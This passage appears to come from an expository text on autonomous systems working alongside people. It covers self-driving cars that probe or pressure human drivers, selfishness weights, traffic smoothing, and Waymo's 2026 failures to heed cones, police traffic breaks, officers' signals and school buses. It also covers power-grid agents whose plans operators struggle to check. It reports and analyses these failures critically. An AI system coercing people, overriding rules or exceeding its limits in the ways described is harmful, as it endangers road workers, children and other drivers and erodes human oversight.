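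A car can also act on people to learn about them. In an extension of the method, the planner keeps a probability for each type of driver, such as attentive or distracted, and receives a bonus for actions that should reduce its uncertainty. If the two types start out equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit, and it falls to 0.47 bits if the driver's reaction makes one of them 90% likely. Cars using this planner inched forward at intersections, nudged towards the next lane or braked slightly in front of someone to see how they would react. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) report that such probing identified driver types significantly better than passive watching. The reward still penalises collisions while the car probes, but braking in front of someone to find out whether they are distracted is most dangerous when they are distracted.

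### When influence becomes coercion

Human drivers do much the same. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a car that starts to nudge into another lane so that the cars there slow down. A car that never did this might wait a very long time at a busy merge, and excessive caution also has dangers. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis of Californian incidents with self-driving cars, which found that human drivers had rear-ended the automated car in 57% of crashes, many of them because it did something unexpected. A car affects the people around it whether or not its planner models the effect, so designers can't avoid the problem by going back to treating people as moving obstacles.

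A good test of a manoeuvre is what happens to the other driver if she refuses to give way. If the car signals, edges towards the line and drops back when she holds her speed, she can refuse with little inconvenience. If it pulls across so that only her brakes can prevent a crash, she has no real choice. The best-response equation doesn't distinguish these cases, since slowing down may be her best response in both. But the same model can calculate the consequences for her of refusing, so a designer could exclude any manoeuvre in which refusal leads to a collision or an emergency stop.

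It also matters how the other driver would have fared if the car had done nothing unusual. Backing up at an intersection offers her a turn she can decline, whereas blocking two lanes takes away options she already had. Traffic rules also matter, because they give people claims that neither R_A nor R_H represents. Drivers expect to let someone in where a lane ends, and a firm merge there relies on that expectation. The same manoeuvre at the head of a queue for an exit takes someone else's place.

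A car that pushes in only as much as human drivers do leaves nobody worse off than they are now in a single merge, but a fleet of such cars can. A person who pushes in is usually unsure whether the other driver will give way, and this uncertainty restrains people. A planner with a good model of human drivers takes less of a risk, and a fleet can repeat the same successful manoeuvre thousands of times a day. If other drivers brake every time, the manoeuvre will delay them and make them brake hard without showing up in crash statistics.

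*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) proposes adding a formal courtesy term to the car's planning, and finds that courtesy helps explain how people drive. It argues that future cars should perhaps be more courteous than human drivers today. The term penalizes discourtesy but does not forbid it, so its effect depends on how much weight the designer gives to other people.

### Choosing how selfish a car should be

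Schwarting and colleagues express this weight as an angle. They took the idea of social value orientation from psychology, where it describes how people divide rewards between themselves and someone else, and built it into a planner for self-driving cars. A driver with angle φ maximises

cos φ × (own reward) + sin φ × (other's reward).

At 0° only the driver's own reward counts, and at 90° only the other person's does. At 45° both count equally, which psychologists call prosocial. Negative angles describe competitive people, who gain from the other's loss.

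If cutting in saves the car 3 seconds and delays another driver by 5, its reward in seconds is 3 cos φ − 5 sin φ, compared with 0 for waiting.

| Orientation | Angle | Value of cutting in | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competitive | −45° | 5.7 | Cut in |
| Egoistic | 0° | 3.0 | Cut in |
| Break-even | about 31° | 0 | Either |
| Prosocial | 45° | −1.4 | Wait |
| Altruistic | 90° | −5.0 | Wait |

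The car cuts in when tan φ is less than 3/5, or φ is below about 31°. Tan φ is the weight the car gives the other driver's time relative to its own, like w in the earlier example of taking over or sharing. At 31°, a second of the other driver's time counts as much as 0.6 seconds of the car's. A competitive car at −45° would even give up 4 seconds of its own time to delay the other driver by 5.

Schwarting and colleagues used the angle mainly to predict people. Their program tries many angles, computes how a driver with each would move, and favours the angles whose predicted paths lie closest to the actual one. They tested it on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. Compared with a baseline that treated other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes, modelling the merge as a game between selfish drivers reduced the error in predicted position by 5%. Assigning each driver the best fixed angle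 reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25%, so most of the improvement came from dropping the assumption that everyone is selfish.

The angle describes a driver's current behavior better than her character. In one of the recorded merges, a driver refuses to make room, then drops back a few seconds later, and closes the gap again once the other car is in. Her estimated angle goes from egoistic to prosocial and back. Merging drivers also appeared more competitive than the others, but that may have more to do with their lane ending than with their character.

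A car that recognises considerate drivers can also take advantage of them. In a simulated left turn across traffic, Schwarting and colleagues' car lets two egoistic drivers pass and turns when an altruistic one slows down. This is sensible and safe, but it delays only the altruistic driver. If every automated car did this, altruistic drivers would be delayed repeatedly. Raising the car's own angle would help, because the car would then give more weight to other drivers' interests. Schwarting and colleagues say that the angle could be a user setting, or could change with the situation and become more competitive during merges. If it is left to the user, a passenger who is late for a train could make the car give less weight to everyone else's time.

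Later researchers trained cars with this formula as the reward. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses the overall reward of the surrounding vehicles as the "other" and argues that the best angle lies between pure selfishness and pure altruism. *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022) aims to have cars form alliances and influence human drivers for the good of the group, because people's altruism varies too much to rely on.

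An altruistic car of this kind can still coerce someone. Suppose it can save thirty drivers one second each by holding up another driver for 20 seconds. The net gain to other people is 10 seconds, so a car at 90° would do it, and the driver it holds up has no more say than she had with a selfish car. The angle determines how much other people count in total, but it doesn't limit what the car may do to any one of them. Schwarting and colleagues handle physical safety separately, as constraints that the planner may not trade away. Designers could treat a right of way as a constraint too.

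*Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) studied how people respond to an automated car that adapts its driving to theirs. Human drivers met the car at intersections in a virtual-reality simulator. This is closer to real negotiation than replaying old recordings, because both sides can react.

### Slowing down for the cars behind

Traffic smoothing is the clearest case of a team metric on the road. In dense traffic, one driver brakes a little, the next brakes a little harder, and cars farther back stop for no visible reason. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes these waves as regular in the morning peak on Interstate 24 in Nashville, where the constant changes of speed raise fuel consumption. A car that keeps a larger gap and a steadier speed can absorb part of a wave before it reaches the cars behind.

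Reinforcement learning can produce a controller that smooths traffic for the drivers behind it. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains a car to reduce the energy used by the 24 simulated human drivers following it in a one-lane simulator. The lead car, directly ahead of the learned car, replays a real journey on Interstate 24. Training on four recorded journeys, all with strong traffic waves, was enough for the controller to handle journeys it had not been trained on.

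The largest road test took place in November 2022. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the CIRCLES consortium, a team of more than 60 researchers from Berkeley, Vanderbilt and other universities, put 100 automated vehicles on Interstate 24. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) reports that the vehicles ran learned controllers and calls this the largest field test of automated vehicles for smoothing traffic. The researchers could observe the results unusually well because 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of the road can follow almost every vehicle.

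*Teaching Cars to Drive* (2025) summarises the outcome as smoother flow, less congestion and lower energy consumption for all drivers. The summary gives no figures, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size. The cameras record more than 150,000 vehicles a day, so the effect of a hundred cars has to be distinguished from a lot of ordinary variation. "All drivers" is also a strong claim, because total energy use can fall while some drivers use more fuel or arrive later.

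A car that smooths out stop-and-go traffic can save the people behind it a lot of braking while delaying them very little. Suppose the car in front alternates between 10 seconds at 20 metres per second and 10 seconds standing still. The smoothing car can drive behind it at a constant 10 metres per second and never stop. It falls up to 100 metres behind while the leader is moving and catches up while the leader stands. It reaches any given spot at most about 10 seconds later than a driver who copied the leader, and this delay does not grow from one wave to the next.

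But a gap of 100 metres attracts drivers from the next lane. If cars keep two seconds apart, each one that moves in delays everyone behind the gap by about two seconds, so ten of them add about 20 seconds. The drivers who change lanes gain, as do those they leave behind in the other lane. The delay falls on people who stay behind the smoothing car and on its own passengers. The 2024 controller learned in a single lane, where nobody can cut in, so its training could not include this delay.

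*Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) also considers a single lane, and says that lane changes and overtaking need much more study. It suggests that drivers are less likely to overtake a car whose controller accounts for the vehicles behind it. This seems plausible if the controller responds when traffic builds up behind the car, but it is less obvious when the driver behind can see open road ahead of the car and doesn't know why it is going so slowly.

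Smoothing is hard to call coercion, because it usually slows the followers only a little and they share the benefit, but they have no say in it. A road authority that lowers a speed limit to prevent jams also slows people down for the common good, but it posts the limit on a sign and answers for it in public. Drivers behind a smoothing car get no explanation and have no one to complain to. Companies that run such cars could at least mark them and publish how they affect travel times, both for the drivers behind them and for traffic as a whole.

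### Keeping close to human driving

A courtesy term, an angle or a smoothing objective requires someone to specify how much other people count. Human-regularised self-play instead uses recorded driving to shape how the car treats other people. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) applied this idea to driving in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, and Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested how much human data it needs in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*.

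As in the kitchen games, ordinary self-play on the road produces conventions that people don't share. The 2026 study gave each simulated car +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. There was no explicit reward for speed, but reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, so an earlier arrival is worth more, and the cars learned to drive very fast and squeeze through narrow gaps.

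To correct this, Cornelisse and colleagues first trained a policy to imitate a small sample of recorded driving. They froze this policy, called the anchor, and trained a new one by self-play with an added penalty:

loss = self-play loss + λ × D(anchor ‖ policy).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the anchor's, and λ sets the weight on that distance. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the anchor brakes 80% of the time at a certain merge and accelerates the other 20%. A policy that brakes 10% of the time has a divergence of 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. If it brakes 60% of the time, the divergence is about 0.09. The policy can therefore depart from human habits when the added reward outweighs the penalty, but large departures incur a large penalty.

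The researchers tested the cars in 10,000 new traffic scenes, in which all the other road users followed their recorded paths.

| Result among recorded road users | Self-play only | With 30 minutes of recordings | With 3 hours of recordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Leaving the road | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Destination reached safely | 96.7% | 96.8% | 97.3% |

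Regularising the cars with half an hour of recordings cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. A leading imitation method trained on 52 days of driving had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%. The regularised cars' remaining collisions were also milder, with the share that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour falling from 23.3% to 2.0%. These cars kept larger distances, cut in less and yielded more at intersections. They took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 for the others. But they left the road more often, so with 30 minutes of recordings the share of completely successful trips barely changed. A designer who looked only at that overall score would miss the large change in how the cars drive around other people.

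The recorded drivers in this test don't react, so a car that forces its way in will hit them, whereas a real driver would often brake. The test therefore shows whether a car can fit in around people who don't react to it, but not how it would drive once it had learned that people give way. Cornelisse and colleagues say that performance on real roads remains an open question. In a set of 200 especially difficult scenes, the at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

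Staying close to human driving also means copying human faults. If most drivers in the recordings follow too closely, the penalty pulls the car towards doing the same. Training corrects some of these faults, since the finished policies did much better than the anchors they started from. But the reward can only correct the faults it covers, which here are collisions and leaving the road. Driving past a pedestrian who is waiting to cross is inconsiderate but rarely causes a crash, so a car could keep doing it however long it trained.

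The car copies the faults of the drivers in its recordings. Cornelisse and colleagues used data from Waymo, the robotaxi company, and took only the self-driving car's path in each scene because it is usually of the highest quality. Their anchor may therefore be more careful than one made from the surrounding traffic. Schwarting and colleagues want cars to behave as people expect, which includes driving more competitively in merges, while *Courteous Autonomous Cars* allows for cars with better manners than people have. These aims conflict wherever people habitually drive badly. To make a car stop for waiting pedestrians more reliably than people do, a designer has to reward stopping or find recordings of drivers who stop.

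## What do the robotaxi failures of 2026 show about working with people on the road?

Waymo, the Alphabet company whose recordings Cornelisse and colleagues used for their anchor, runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. Waymo says they make over half a million trips a week on city streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In 2026 some of these cars drove into lanes closed for construction, and others passed stopped school buses. One tried to get past police who were holding back traffic, and another left a stop line where an officer had halted it. In each case, people outside the car had used cones, gestures, flashing lights or their own vehicles to signal what it should do.

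A car can disregard such a signal because it doesn't recognise the signal (perception), loses track of it (memory), ranks something else above it (priorities), or acts on a wrong answer from a person it consults (the human link). Only a wrong ranking could count as a value error, and better cameras won't fix one. The main evidence on causes is Waymo's own account of its faults, in the recall reports it files with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo owns the cars, so a recall usually means that it updates their software.

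### Driving into closed lanes

Waymo's freeway service started in November 2025 in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to CBS News. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Because the cars hadn't recognised the signs, they can't have ranked them below other considerations.

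On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off the next lane and entered active construction. Waymo says the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much priority on avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

A simple model shows why these two faults look alike from outside. Suppose a car can avoid a hazard ahead by moving into the next lane. Let q be its estimate of the probability that the lane is closed, C the cost its designers set for entering a closed lane, and H the cost of staying near the hazard. The car moves over when

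q × C < H.

With H = 10 and C = 100 (made-up numbers), the car moves into the lane when q is below 0.1. A car with poor recognition might put q at 0.05 for a lane that is plainly coned off, and enter it. A car with perfect recognition (q = 1) would also enter if its designers had set C at 8. Engineers could tell the two apart by replaying the scene with q set to 1, meaning that the lane is certainly closed. The first car would then stay out, but the second would still enter.

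By Waymo's account, the cars gave too much weight to avoiding one danger relative to another. That error puts road workers at risk, but even the second car would not be ignoring their safety or trading it for a faster trip. Passengers can be at risk too. Elliot Slade told CBS News that in May his robotaxi sped up in a construction zone, despite signs and lights, and that police chased it.

Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May and later recalled 3,871 cars. In the first version of its report, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised improvements in general terms. The amended version of 2 July describes the update, which improves recognition of construction zones, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. In the model, the first two changes correct q and raise C, and the third reduces the harm when the car enters a construction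 zone anyway. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote staff help more. It began resuming freeway service on 25 June.

Closed-lane incidents continued after the repair. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the next recall filing that Waymo's cars had eight more between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Waymo had tried to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes with another software update on 6 November, three days before the last three incidents. Wilkins also quotes a description of the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He credits the quote to California's regulator but links to Waymo's filing. The wording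 again suggests a fault in recognition, though it doesn't rule out a fault of priorities as well.

### Trying to pass the police

In a traffic break, a police car with its lights on zigzags slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, usually so that people can remove debris or deal with an accident on the road ahead. On 6 November, a Waymo came up behind California Highway Patrol units doing this on Interstate 280 in San Francisco and tried to pass them, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked the shoulder too. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

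Neither Potter nor Rivers gives a cause. The car probably detected the police vehicles as objects, since it tried to go round them. It may not have recognised that their movements were an order to stay behind, which would be a fault of perception in a broad sense. Or it may have recognised emergency vehicles but had no rule against overtaking them. The June update had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but Waymo says the improvement applies when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone, which the car on I-280 may not have done.

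In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan recalls that he had never heard of a traffic break when he first encountered one. He slowed down anyway, because a police officer swerving across the road with lights on obviously wanted other cars to keep back. A human driver can apply a general idea of police authority to a manoeuvre he has never seen. Designers who prepare a car for each kind of police signal separately will miss some. Missing a traffic break matters because the people working farther up the road believe that no cars are coming.

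California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which permits driverless cars in the state, acted within days.

| Date in November 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 6 | A Waymo tries to pass the traffic break on I-280 |
| 9 | Three cars enter coned-off freeway lanes |
| 11 | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways |
| 17 | The DMV makes its order public |
| 17 or 18 | Waymo suspends driverless freeway trips across the United States |
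| 19 | Waymo files two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for manual traffic control |

Press accounts differ on some details. CBS News reports the nationwide pause alongside the DMV's statement of 17 November, whereas Hogan dates the pause to 18 November. The DMV also cited three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter dates this to 5 November. If so, it is among the filing's first eight incidents, but Potter may have misdated the incident of 9 November. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the three cars entered on separate occasions, whereas CBS News treats them as one incident. The filing's count for the autumn is eleven either way.

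The DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working, even after Waymo's corrections. Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". Eleven incidents of the same kind in 40 days, after a recall for the same problem, are hard to regard as isolated, though they may be rare as a proportion of Waymo's trips. To resume freeway service, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Each November recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Rivers reports that, as of 30 November, Waymo had no lasting fix for closed lanes and was keeping its driverless cars off freeways.

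### When the officer disappears from view

The recall for manual traffic control stems from a collision on 8 May 2026, which TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* describes based on Waymo's filing. Police were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and a Waymo stopped at the line when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car. When the intersection looked clear, the car drove in and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

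The car's perception worked at first, since it obeyed the officer. TecnoAndroid concludes that the car kept no memory of the gesture, and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* draws the same conclusion from the filing. That is the most likely explanation, but the car may instead have stored the order and then treated a clear intersection as a good enough reason to go, which would be a fault in its priorities.

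A car needs memory because its camera cannot distinguish a hidden officer from an absent one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that officers change their signals at random, once every 30 seconds on average. If an officer who signaled the car to stop has been out of sight for 3 seconds, the chance that the order still holds is e^(−3/30), or about 90%. A car that acts only on what it currently sees cannot take the earlier order into account. This is why each robot in the Dec-POMDP acts on its whole history of observations.

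A better estimate would have helped on 8 May, but it isn't the right basis for obeying a police officer. Once the officer has been out of sight for a minute, the chance falls to about 14%, but a careful human driver would still wait, or creep forward to look for the officer, because the officer decides when the driver can go. Designers can make the car do the same by keeping an order in force until the officer, or someone else with authority, cancels it. The car then needs a way to get help if the officer never reappears.

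Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and completed it on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. That was almost six months after the collision. The filing came even later, partly because NHTSA and Waymo were discussing how the cars should handle officers' signals.

### School buses

Drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo had come out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped bus. Waymo's own inquiry then found a fault in features meant to make its cars considerate. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these features keep the cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A car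 would stop for a school bus, calculate that it might be holding up the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on while the lights were still flashing.

These features had been in the software for some time without causing this failure. It began after a release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The software then sometimes predicted that the car was impeding a vehicle at a school-bus stop, and the car moved because the software already ranked getting out of the way above staying put. A car with the opposite ranking would have been safe even with a bad prediction, and Waymo's update corrected the ranking.

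The behaviour led to 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025 but no collisions. It also shows a weakness in the courtesy terms that researchers have proposed for self-driving cars. A car that weighs the bus driver's convenience against everything else can endanger the bus's passengers. The car should consider courtesy only when choosing among actions that the rule about stopped buses allows.

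Every Waymo had had the fix for almost two months when one passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to Waymo's remote staff: "Is this a school bus with active signals?" A remote assistant in Michigan answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, and the car drove past.

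The decisive error was human, and the car's software had asked the right question. But designers also choose how much a remote answer counts. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the car puts the chance of active signals at 80%, and that remote assistants get one answer in 50 wrong. The odds of 4 to 1 are then multiplied by 0.02/0.98 after a "No", which leaves a chance of about 7.5% that children are crossing under the protection of those signals. Against the cost of waiting another minute, 7.5% is far too high. A designer could require a second answer, or make the car wait until its own cameras agree. (How far human supervision can be relied on is a larger question, and so are the legal rules for automated vehicles.)

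The Straits Times reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering nearly 3,000 cars, into whether the 2025 update had failed. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. This doesn't show that the original ranking error survived, because the same visible failure can return for a different reason after engineers have removed the first one. In Austin, the car went ahead because a person told it there were no active signals.

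### What the crash record shows

Despite these failures, Waymo has a strong crash record. Using its own data through 2025, the company estimates that its cars get into 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries, 83% fewer that trigger airbags and 92% fewer that injure pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. It also claims 95% fewer serious crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* offers an independent check, covering 78 crashes between 15 August 2025 and 16 March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or triggered an airbag. Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

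| What happened | Crashes |
| --- | --- |
| Another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction | 12 |
| Someone crashed into a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Other vehicles crashed and nobody hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault mixed or unclear | 4 |

Understanding AI judges that Waymo could have prevented few of these crashes and that the review fits the company's safety claims. In 24 crashes, another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo at a stop sign or stoplight. The reviewer worked from crash reports written by Waymo, which limits how independent the check is, but it would be hard to misreport a car hitting a Waymo that was waiting at a red light.

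The most serious crash in which a moving Waymo may have been partly at fault was in Santa Monica in January 2026. A girl got out of a car in a queue near her school and crossed quickly between two vehicles. A Waymo travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo says that the car had slowed to 6 miles per hour by then, and that a human driver could not have stopped as fast. It is unclear whether the car should already have been going more slowly, at drop-off time and 40 feet from a zone with a limit of 15 miles per hour. NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026), and the NTSB is conducting its own.

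In most of the other cases where Waymo may have contributed to a crash, Understanding AI found that the car had been too cautious. In October 2025, for example, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, 30 metres past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles drove around it. After more than two minutes, a fifth swung out and collided with a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two of the people in the truck complained of back pain.

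Another Waymo ran over the foot of a teenager who had climbed out while it was moving, then stayed on the foot for more than eight minutes. But moving after hitting someone can also injure them further. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor, pulled over after a collision and dragged a woman about 20 feet. A fixed rule to stay or to pull over isn't safe, because the right action depends on where the injured person is.

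Drivers have also run into Waymos that stopped without a clear need. One Waymo braked because it detected a possible emergency vehicle nearby, which may not have existed, and a driver hit it from behind. Making the cars more sensitive to police and cones, in order to fix the November failures, could cause more crashes like this. If, to use made-up numbers, a car meets a real closure once in 10,000 freeway miles and wrongly detects one every 5,000 miles, two out of three of its emergency stops will be unnecessary, and they will happen in fast traffic. A car that slows down gradually while it works out what the cones mean does less damage when it is wrong, so the reduced speed in Waymo's June update makes sense.

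### How a good average can hide a bad exception

The crash statistics miss these failures partly because the data end too early. Waymo's 82% figure stops at the end of 2025, at most two months after its freeway service began, and the review of 78 crashes ends almost four weeks before the first closed-lane event in the June recall report. Neither could reflect the construction incidents, the collision of 8 May or the traffic break. The school-bus violations of autumn 2025 fall within both periods, but they caused no collisions, so they don't count as crashes.

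An injury rate counts only cases in which someone gets hurt, so more data wouldn't remove the problem. A car that drives through a construction zone at speed and misses everyone adds miles to Waymo's record but no injuries, even though it endangered the workers and may hit someone the next time.

An average can also improve while one group fares worse. In an invented example, human drivers have 1,000 injury crashes over a certain distance, 20 of them involving road workers, and robotaxis have 180 over the same distance, an 82% reduction. If 40 of those 180 involved road workers, crashes involving them would have doubled despite the overall reduction. Waymo's 92% reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians is some evidence against such a pattern for people on foot in general. But road workers on freeways are a tiny part of that group, so the figure is weak evidence about their risk. Whether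 gains to other people could justify a greater risk to workers depends on how designers weigh users against bystanders.

In rare situations, a fleet's failures also come in groups. Human drivers make different mistakes, but thousands of Waymos run the same software, which is how seven of them could enter construction lanes in the Bay Area on one day. In May, Waymo paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets. An advantage of shared software is that one good repair reaches every car. In 2025, Waymo took 12 days to send its school-bus fix to the whole fleet.

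These failures don't prove that Waymo's cars are worse than people at school buses or roadworks. Comparing them would require knowing how often each passes a stopped bus or enters a closed lane, as a share of the times it meets one. Human drivers do these things too. Of the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin, only one was the Waymo described by the NTSB. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses before deciding on the 2025 recall, but the recall report gives no rates.

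The record does show that Waymo's cars had faults in responding to particular people and that the company's first repairs didn't always work. A low injury rate on city streets doesn't change that. But the freeway failures don't justify taking the cars off city streets, where Waymo's figures suggest more human driving would mean more injuries. The DMV's order fits this evidence well because it stopped driverless trips only on the roads where the cars had repeatedly driven in among workers.

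## What do human operators need from a learned agent in power-grid control?

Engineers in a grid control room can refuse an agent's proposal before anything happens on the grid, which gives them more power over the agent than police officers had over the Waymo cars they tried to stop. But to refuse sensibly, they need time to check the proposal and some understanding of what it would do. Grid agents usually learn in simulators without operators, where a plan that nobody could understand scores as well as a simple one.

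### The operator's job

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations, wind farms and solar parks to the local networks that supply homes and businesses. Power spreads over every available route according to the laws of physics, so operators can't choose which line it takes. When a line drops out, its power immediately moves to the remaining lines. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) explains that operators must keep each line within its thermal limit, keep the voltage in a safe range, and balance generation with consumption. An overloaded line heats up and can sag dangerously close to the ground.

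Operators also prepare for possible failures. Under the N−1 rule, the grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any one element, such as a line or a transformer. Otherwise, a lightning strike that disconnects one line can overload a second, whose loss overloads a third, until a whole region loses power.

When a line is overloaded, operators can change the grid's layout, or topology, by disconnecting a line or splitting a substation. A substation is a junction where lines, generators and consumers connect to metal bars called busbars. Opening the switch between two busbars splits the junction in two, so power takes different routes. Operators can also redispatch, which means asking one power plant to produce less and another to produce more, or curtail the output of a wind or solar farm. The grid company pays for redispatch and curtailment, whereas Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues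 (2025) describe switching as "virtually free" in *RL2Grid*. They add that engineers disagree about how often equipment can safely be switched without wearing it out.

A single substation can have more than 65,000 configurations, so operators mostly use the ones they know from experience. Their job is also getting harder. Van der Sar and colleagues cite projections that Dutch energy consumption will grow by 30% between 2024 and 2033, while the share of controllable energy sources falls by about 40%. A learned agent could find useful configurations that operators have never tried.

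### A cheap fix and an easy one

In an invented example, three identical lines, each with a capacity of 100 megawatts (MW), carry a total of 240 MW from a windy coast to a city. Each line carries 80 MW, so none is overloaded. But if one line fails, the other two must carry 120 MW each. To satisfy the N−1 rule, the operator has to reduce the total to 200 MW for the three hours of strong wind.

An agent that minimises cost finds six switching steps, at four substations, that reroute 40 MW for free. The operator could instead curtail 40 MW of wind and have a gas plant near the city replace it. At €100 per megawatt-hour, this would cost €12,000. She could also reroute 20 MW with two switching steps at one substation and redispatch the other 20 MW for €6,000.

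The operator chooses the combined plan because she has used that substation layout before and can undo it in minutes. With the agent's plan, she would have to check after each of the six steps that the grid could survive the loss of any single element. For a grid with 60 elements, that makes 360 cases, compared with 120 for the combined plan. A computer can run these checks quickly, but if a switch jams after the fourth step of the agent's plan, she will have to run the grid in a layout she has never seen.

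Her caution can make sense even in purely financial terms. If each switching step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a blackout that costs €2 million, the expected costs are:

| Plan | Switching steps | Redispatch | Expected blackout cost | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's plan | 6 | €0 | €12,000 | €12,000 |
| Combined plan | 2 | €6,000 | €4,000 | €10,000 |
| Redispatch only | 0 | €12,000 | €0 | €12,000 |

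But if the chance is only 1 in 10,000, the agent's plan costs €1,200 and the combined plan €6,400, so the operator is being too careful. To tell which case she is in, she needs evidence of how reliably the agent's plans work on the real grid.

### How grid agents learn, and what their reward leaves out

In 2019 RTE, the French transmission operator, started a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which entrants' agents control a simulated grid in five-minute steps. Since 2020 the contests have used Grid2Op, RTE's open-source simulator. The first contest had a grid of 14 substations, and agents could only change its layout. The next had 36 substations and about 65,000 possible actions. Later contests added control over generators, more renewable power, and an opponent program that disconnects lines without warning. A run ends if any consumer or generator is cut off.

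*RL2Grid* is a set of 39 standard training tasks that Marchesini and colleagues built on Grid2Op together with grid companies. At each step the agent receives

R = α × survival + β × line margin + η × cost,

where α, β and η are weights. The survival term is a small bonus for every step that the grid stays up. The line margin is the gap between what the lines carry and what they could carry, and it turns negative when they are overloaded. The cost term charges the agent for redispatch and for energy lost on the way. The reward has no term for the number of switching steps or for the time an operator would need to understand them. In the example above, an agent with this reward would prefer the six-step plan to the two-step plan if both left the lines equally loaded. (Adding people's goals to a reward is one remedy, with difficulties of its own.)

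Marchesini and colleagues found that successful agents tend to reconfigure the grid actively, whereas human operators prefer to keep its usual layout. They built the operators' habits into the agents as fixed rules instead of changing the reward. Under the idle rule, the agent does nothing as long as every line is below 95% of its capacity. Under the recovery rule, the agent uses these periods to restore the original layout, one substation at a time. The table shows the average share of a month that agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, kept the grid running.

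| Simulated grid | No added rule | Idle rule | Recovery rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, with surprise outages | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, with surprise outages and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

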